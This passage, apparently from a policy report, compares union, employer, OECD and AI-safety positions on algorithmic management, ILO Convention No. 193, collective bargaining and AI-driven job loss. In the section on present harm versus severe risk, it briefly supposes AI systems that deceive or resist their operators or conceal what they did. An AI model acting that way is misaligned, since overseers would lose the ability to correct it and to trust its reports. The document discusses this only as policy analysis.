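If an employer's program marks the warehouse packer with sensor gloves as too slow and she loses three days' shifts, her problem is much the same as the courier's. But Convention No. 193 gives her no right to an explanation, a review or a copy of her data, because her employer is not a digital labour platform. She might be covered if she had found the same job through a gig-work app.

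Other laws may help her, depending on where she works, and Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* compares their protections. In the EU, data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but an employer may avoid that rule by involving a manager in the decision. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions by high-risk systems, a category that includes several uses in employment. However, the Act does not give every employee the explanation followed by review that the convention provides. Outside the EU, protection is less consistent, and some data protection laws partly exclude workers.

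In 2025 the OECD published a survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers worked in firms that used at least one tool for algorithmic management, such as software that allocates tasks or monitors working time. The average for the European countries surveyed was 79%. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used such tools had at least one concern about how trustworthy the tools were.

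These figures describe managers' firms, not the share of workers disciplined through software, and a firm with one simple scheduling program counts the same as one that tracks workers' every movement. Even so, algorithmic management is clearly common far outside the platform economy.

The Wolters Kluwer article suggests that the convention could become a benchmark for other workplaces, because warehouse packers face the same imbalance of information and power as platform couriers. It cites the ILO's 2011 convention on domestic workers, which anticipated broader standards on informal work and on violence and harassment. ILO members would still have to negotiate any wider standard, and employers who accepted flexible rules for platforms might resist similar rules for every warehouse and office.

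Even for platform workers, the convention falls short of most of what the L20 had demanded in July 2025.

| L20 demand, 2025 | Convention No. 193, for platform workers |
|---|---|
| Stop using systems that violate workers' rights | "Responsible use" consistent with fundamental rights; no express duty to stop a system |
| Human power to override decisions | "Appropriate human involvement"; no express power to override |
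| Informed, uncoerced consent to monitoring | Notice before work begins, but no requirement of consent |
| Bargaining over introduction and use | Information for unions and a general right to bargain, but no specific right to bargain over algorithms |
| Protection along the AI supply chain | Data labellers and content moderators who work through platforms |

The most important gap is in the row on bargaining. A change to a rating system can cut the earnings of thousands of couriers at once, but the rights to an explanation and a review are individual. De Stefano argues that responsible use must include promoting collective bargaining over these systems, because governments must respect bargaining as a fundamental right. Bot Populi reads the text more cautiously and finds no guarantee of bargaining over algorithms and no right for unions to help design or change them.

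### Ratification, trade secrets and the missing recommendation

The convention will enter into force 12 months after two countries have registered their ratifications, according to the law firm Garrigues, so it cannot bind any country before June 2027. It will take effect in each later country a year after ratification. BWI's *Mauritius* reported that union leaders in Mauritius met the labour minister in September 2026 to press for ratification.

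MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu write in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, a briefing from a law firm that advises employers, that the United States is unlikely to ratify the convention. American couriers would then lack its protection, but American platforms would still have to follow the rules in countries that ratify, which must apply them to platforms operating on their territory. The ILO cannot fine a government that breaks its promises, though ILO members can file complaints that may lead to investigations.

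Trade secrets could limit the convention's effect. Article 24 requires governments to protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information" but does not define it. A platform might tell a suspended courier that its fraud checks are confidential. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, fears that companies will use the clause to keep their algorithms opaque. It also regrets that the text does not require governments to test whether secrecy is necessary and proportionate.

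De Stefano replies that the clause cannot override the rights to information and explanation elsewhere in the convention, a point Mexico's government made during the talks. His argument has some force, because a right to an explanation would mean little if a company could cancel it at will. Governments could also, as Bot Populi proposes, ask platforms for overall figures such as how many accounts they suspend and how often a review reverses a suspension. These figures would reveal a good deal about a system without exposing its code.

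The recommendation might have answered some of these questions, but delegates ran out of time to finish it. According to Derechos Digitales, negotiators had moved several provisions out of the draft convention and into the recommendation, so the delay also left unions without those provisions. ITUC-Asia Pacific (2026) noted that the conference asked the Governing Body to take the matter up in November 2026. A finished recommendation would not be binding, but it could give courts and labour ministries a common reading of phrases such as "appropriate human involvement".

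### The OECD's voluntary guidance

While the ILO negotiated duties for governments, the OECD published advice for companies, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, on 19 February 2026. Due diligence means that a company looks for harm its business might cause, tries to prevent or reduce it, checks the results and reports on them. The guidance needs no ratification and is not limited to platforms, so the packer's employer could start following it at once, but it is voluntary, so the employer could also ignore it.

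The guidance is "risk-agnostic", meaning it offers one method for dealing with any kind of risk and does not set separate rules for particular harms. A warehouse company would follow the same steps for a program that leaks customers' addresses, one that screens out older job applicants and one that pushes packers to work dangerously fast. It might decide that the leak was most urgent and address the packers' safety later.

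TUAC objected to this approach. Since 2019 it had asked for protection against specific harms, such as intrusive monitoring and biased hiring software. Under a general method, the company decides how much attention these harms deserve, and managers may underrate harms they do not suffer themselves. The packers know best how the target speed affects their wrists, but the company may never find out if it does not ask them.

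The OECD could pair its risk-agnostic method with a short list of workplace harms that every employer should check for. The case for a risk-agnostic text is that AI changes quickly and companies use it in very different ways, so a list of harms from early 2026 could soon be out of date, and a bank and a warehouse would need different lists. A business that works in many countries can also add a general method to the checks it already runs.

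Unions have one way to put pressure on companies, through the complaints system under the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises, which its due diligence guidance is meant to support. Each participating government runs a national contact point, where a union can bring a complaint against a multinational and ask for mediation. The contact point cannot order the company to restore a worker's shifts or stop using the software that cut them.

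## How labour's view compares with those of employers, safety advocates and others

Unions argue that AI's effect on workers depends largely on who decides how it is used. Management can use software that times warehouse packers to find workstations that slow people down, or to choose which people to dismiss. Unions therefore want bargaining power for workers as well as technical safeguards, since a system can work exactly as its owner intends and still harm the workers it is used to manage.

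*Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026) cites internal documents which suggest that Amazon collects "hundreds of data points" for an AI model of this risk. A perfectly accurate model could help managers spot an organising drive earlier, which would leave workers worse off than if the model were faulty.

Digital-rights groups share the unions' dislike of surveillance, but they tend to start from people's control over their own data. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that this leaves a gap, because an employer can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. They cite research by Eurofound, an EU agency, that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with more strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. De Stefano assisted the workers' group at the ILO and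 is not a neutral observer, but the distinction is sound, because a target can hurt a packer's wrists even if her employer collected the data lawfully.

### Consultation or bargaining?

Employers and unions agree that workers should have a say in AI at work but disagree about what should happen when workers object. After a consultation, management can still decide alone, but if collective bargaining fails, the union may be able to strike.

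In September 2024 the L7 and its employer counterpart, the Business 7 (B7), agreed on a joint text, *Shaping the advancement of Artificial Intelligence through social dialogue*. In it they asked G7 governments to give unions and employers a role in the design, introduction and monitoring of AI at work, including "appropriate consultations", and information and training for workers and their representatives. They also wanted a fair distribution of the gains, and national and local bodies in which governments, employers and unions would monitor AI. The text mentions collective bargaining only as one of the ILO's fundamental rights that AI policy should respect, so an employer could support the whole text without agreeing to bargain over any particular system.

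The *B20-L20 Statement 2025* (2025), issued jointly by the G20's employer and union groups, calls worries about privacy and "possible job destruction or displacement" legitimate and asks for appropriate regulation. But most of its text on digital technology concerns skills, infrastructure and the cost of data. It supports collective bargaining in general but does not call for a duty to bargain over AI, which the L20 on its own demanded from ministers the same year.

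Unions ask for more in documents that employers do not co-sign. The *Joint Submission to the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the ITUC, the digital-rights organisations Derechos Digitales and Foxglove, and the ILAW Network of labour lawyers, said that employers must bargain before they deploy an AI system and again before they change it significantly. In the United States, the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed involving workers even earlier, during research and development. *Tekoälyn käyttö työelämässä tarvitsee sitovat pelisäännöt* (2026), from Finunions, the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, rejected participation in which workers are only told or heard afterwards.

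Employers have practical reasons to prefer consultation to negotiation. A company may update its software every few weeks, and it could fall behind competitors if it had to negotiate each change. Management also has to answer for the results. At the ILO, employers added that detailed rules could slow innovation and expose trade secrets. Martin Krzywdzinski, a researcher involved in a German study covered in heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, acknowledged that talks with works councils, the elected bodies that represent a firm's employees, can occasionally slow the introduction of new systems, but he thought the time well spent.

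Evidence from Sweden poses a difficulty for the unions' side, because it suggests that a legal duty to negotiate does not ensure negotiation over AI. Swedish law generally obliges employers bound by a collective agreement to negotiate before important changes, though they can usually decide alone if the talks fail. *AI kommer i små steg* (Feldbaum, 2026) reports that 83% of the workplace branches of Unionen, a large white-collar union, have seen AI introduced, but only 16% have negotiated over it. AI arrives in small steps, and branches find it hard to know which step calls for negotiation. For example, a new button in the scheduling program may look too minor to discuss, but a year later the program may be setting everyone's shifts.

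### Employers who have agreed to more

Some employers have gone beyond the joint statements. At the Paris summit of February 2025, more than 70 signed a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work. It commits them to collective bargaining, union consultation, training and better labour standards in the AI supply chain, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). UNI's Christy Hoffman praised the signatories but said the pledge was "not a replacement for regulation". Companies that volunteer for such a pledge are probably those least opposed to unions, so the pledge is weak evidence of what other employers would accept.

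Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced a partnership in December 2023. The company agreed to share information about AI trends with union leaders, draw on workers' views as it developed the technology, and work with unions on public policy. It also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when workers tried to organise. The partnership gives unions unusual access to a developer, but it does not set rules for the many other employers who buy Microsoft's software.

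Some unions have secured AI protections through contracts with individual employers. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* describes three American cases. One concerns SEIU Local 668, whose members include Pennsylvania state employees. Its lessons include seeking broad agreements that protect many kinds of worker and using "impact bargaining", in which a union negotiates over the effects of a management decision. Representatives of the state said that involving workers as experts had improved its AI policies. Allwork.Space's *Union Bargaining Tables Are Writing America's Workplace AI Rules* finds similar agreements "from Microsoft to Hollywood".

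Few American workers can bargain this way. Nearly 90% of the workforce, about 130 million people, have no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The packer is probably one of them. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that Congress could turn union-negotiated rules into federal policy. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and others, argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers deploy AI. Both proposals need legislation, so bargaining cannot simply replace regulation where unions are weak.

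### Does consultation help?

Both sides cite surveys to support involving workers. In early 2022 the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries (OECD, 2024). Workers and employers were generally very positive about AI's effect on performance and working conditions, though some worried about job losses. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, the survey's main report, says that training and consultation were "associated with better outcomes for workers". Cazes, an OECD economist, found a similar pattern in European data. Among firms that adopted technologies with AI components, those with some form of worker representation had better working conditions.

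The L7 and B7 wrote that such results show that consultation benefits both workers and employers. That is too strong for a correlation, since firms that consult their staff may also be better employers in other ways, and workers who already trust their managers may be more likely to say they were consulted. The surveys do not show how much would change if a reluctant employer had to consult.

The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with over 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers across 13 countries. A larger sample makes the correlations more precise but does not by itself show what causes them.

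The OECD has run an experiment, which can give better evidence of cause and effect. *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes a laboratory exercise in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on a version that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

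Aloisi and De Stefano treat this as evidence that participation improves innovation. The result is encouraging, but it rests on participants' own judgement of a simulated system, and the researchers want trials with more people, sectors and countries. German works councils have legal rights over monitoring technology, so managers there are used to needing their agreement. An American employer could hold the same meeting and ignore the result. None of this evidence settles whether workers do better with a right to bargain than with a right to be consulted.

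### Present harm or severe risk?

AI-safety advocates prioritise the severe risks of the most capable systems, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control, mainly because such harm could be enormous and, unlike lost wages that a court can order an employer to repay, impossible to undo. Unions reply that software is already costing people pay and jobs, and that the companies building advanced AI gain influence when governments concentrate on dangers that only those companies claim to understand.

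The two agendas conflicted in 2023, when the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In October, shortly before the summit opened, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union confederation, coordinated an open letter to the prime minister with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, complaining that the summit excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI and focused on remote existential risks while people were already losing jobs because of algorithms.

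Unions and safety advocates both call for humans to stay in control of AI, but they mean different things. Unions want a supervisor to be able to overrule the software and restore a packer's shifts. Safety advocates want people to be able to understand, correct and shut down an advanced system, even one that might deceive or resist its operators. An employer could easily meet the safety advocates' standard and still fail the unions'. If Amazon's managers used a model to watch for union activity, for example, they would be firmly in control of it, and the union would see their control as the problem.

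Unions and safety advocates each need part of what the other wants. A contract that lets a supervisor overrule the software gives workers little protection if the software conceals what it did, so the union's safeguard depends on technical control. But a company with perfect technical control of its software can still use it against its staff. The L20's demand that employers stop using systems that violate workers' rights also resembles the safety advocates' demand for an ability to shut systems down, although the reasons for a shutdown would differ.

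By 2026 the ITUC had adopted some of the safety advocates' policy ideas. In their April submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the ITUC and its partners regretted that governments cannot yet test many AI products for harm to workers before they reach the market. They added that AI companies do not know the full effects of their products on workers. They also listed California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, as an example of effective governance because it protects employees who report safety risks.

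SB 53's whistleblower rules mainly protect safety staff at the developers of very large models who report catastrophic dangers, so a packer who reports that a program sets an unsafe pace would have to rely on other laws. Derechos Digitales, Foxglove, the ILAW Network and the ITUC noted in their submission that workers who override an unsafe instruction from an AI system fear being penalised for "low efficiency".

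Testing before sale has limits too. A laboratory test can show whether a scheduling program treats older workers worse, but not what pace a particular warehouse will demand. The submission proposes assessing a system's impact with union participation before, during and after its introduction, and recommending a moratorium if the system proves incompatible with human rights. It also suggests making both the employer and the software vendor liable, so that they cannot blame each other and leave the worker with nobody to sue.

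Unions have found other allies for this middle position. In the *São Luís Declaration* (2024), the G20's civil-society (C20), labour (L20), think-tank (T20) and women's (W20) groups wrote that AI could help achieve the UN's development goals if people shape it to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Governments and AI developers use similar language.

The argument over priorities continues. At the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in mid-2026, a UN scientific panel presented its preliminary report, which warned of catastrophe caused by people misusing AI or by AI acting on its own. It also warned that AI could displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital. The ITUC and Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, welcomed the attention to inequality and displacement, according to Education International's *New United Nations report reveals need for stronger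 international oversight* (2026). But they said the discussion had neglected AI's impact on work and the role of collective bargaining.

### Job quality or job loss?

Most union demands on AI concern the quality of existing jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano defend this emphasis, writing that public debate is about how many jobs might disappear, while software already allocates tasks to millions of workers and assesses their performance. They cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger "mid-cap" EU companies used AI or algorithmic management. Thirty-six percent named performance monitoring as a current use.

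Several 2026 studies support the view that AI has not yet destroyed jobs on a large scale. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment at their own firm over the previous three years. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity in European firms by 4% without reducing their workforces in the short run. Workers at those firms also earned higher wages. *The employment impact of AI*, published by the OECD on 1 December 2026, found no widespread displacement, and few firms said AI had played a major role in cutting staff.

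But counting job cuts can miss people firms never hired, since a firm can keep the same number of staff while taking on fewer beginners. In Austrian case studies for an OECD project, Petzlberger (2026) found no mass layoffs due to AI, but found that it prevents firms from hiring new employees. Clerical roles shrank while roles in AI and data science grew. The OECD's December brief also identified a larger risk for early-career and low-skilled workers and for people at large employers.

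This is awkward for a strategy that relies on workplace bargaining. Graduates who cannot find work have no employer to negotiate with and usually no union. A contract that protects existing staff from dismissal might make the problem worse if the company responds by leaving vacancies unfilled. Unions could bargain for a minimum number of trainees, but that helps only where they already have a contract.

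Past effects are also a weak guide to future ones. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. Both changes are small, and both are guesses about a technology that is improving quickly. Some forecasters expect AI to do most expert work within a few years. Strikes put pressure on employers because employers need the strikers, so if these forecasters are right, unions would lose much of their leverage, on top of the lost jobs, just when they had the most to negotiate about.

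TUAC has begun to address larger disruption. According to its *Technology and digital policy*, it told a Nordic-Baltic conference on adult skills in Finland, around the start of September 2026, that retraining "will not be enough" for the economic disruption that probably lies ahead. It wanted job creation alongside training. This develops its 2018 complaint that too many proposals began and ended with education. Later in September it argued that rebuilding workers' bargaining power was the key to managing AI at work, though this would help people with jobs more than those shut out of work.

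Other union proposals would share the gains more widely. Hoffman called for shorter hours and higher wages in Eco-Business' *Q&A*. At their workshop in September 2025, the L20 and the T20, the G20's think-tank group, went further. They called for social dialogue and policy to prevent large-scale job losses, which they said had already begun, and wanted companies to pay for redundancies and retraining. They also listed "the need for a basic income grant" as a subject for joint research. A regular payment to people without work would reach the graduate whom no contract covers, but the groups did not propose an amount or a way to pay for it, or include it among their demands.

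### The political power of AI companies

Redistribution on that scale would need governments to tax or regulate the companies that profit most from AI, and unions fear those companies' political influence. In 2026, the ITUC added OpenAI, the investment firm Apollo and the French Bolloré Group to its report on companies that it says undermine democracy. *La CSI désigne les entreprises qui menacent la démocratie*, an article in Syndicalisme Hebdo, the magazine of the French union confederation CFDT, quotes the ITUC's general charges that companies are hostile to democracy at work, interfere in democratic life and now seem to be trying to take political power directly. The article's detailed allegations concern Bolloré.

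Political spending by people in the AI industry shows why unions worry. Fortune (2025) reported in August that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future, a $100 million network set up to support American politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. This may not be why the ITUC listed OpenAI, and a donation by its president is not a donation by the company. The network's backers consider much proposed regulation cumbersome and want to protect innovation. Unions can accept that some rules are badly designed and still object to the imbalance, because a packer with no contract depends on legislators for protection and cannot match that spending.
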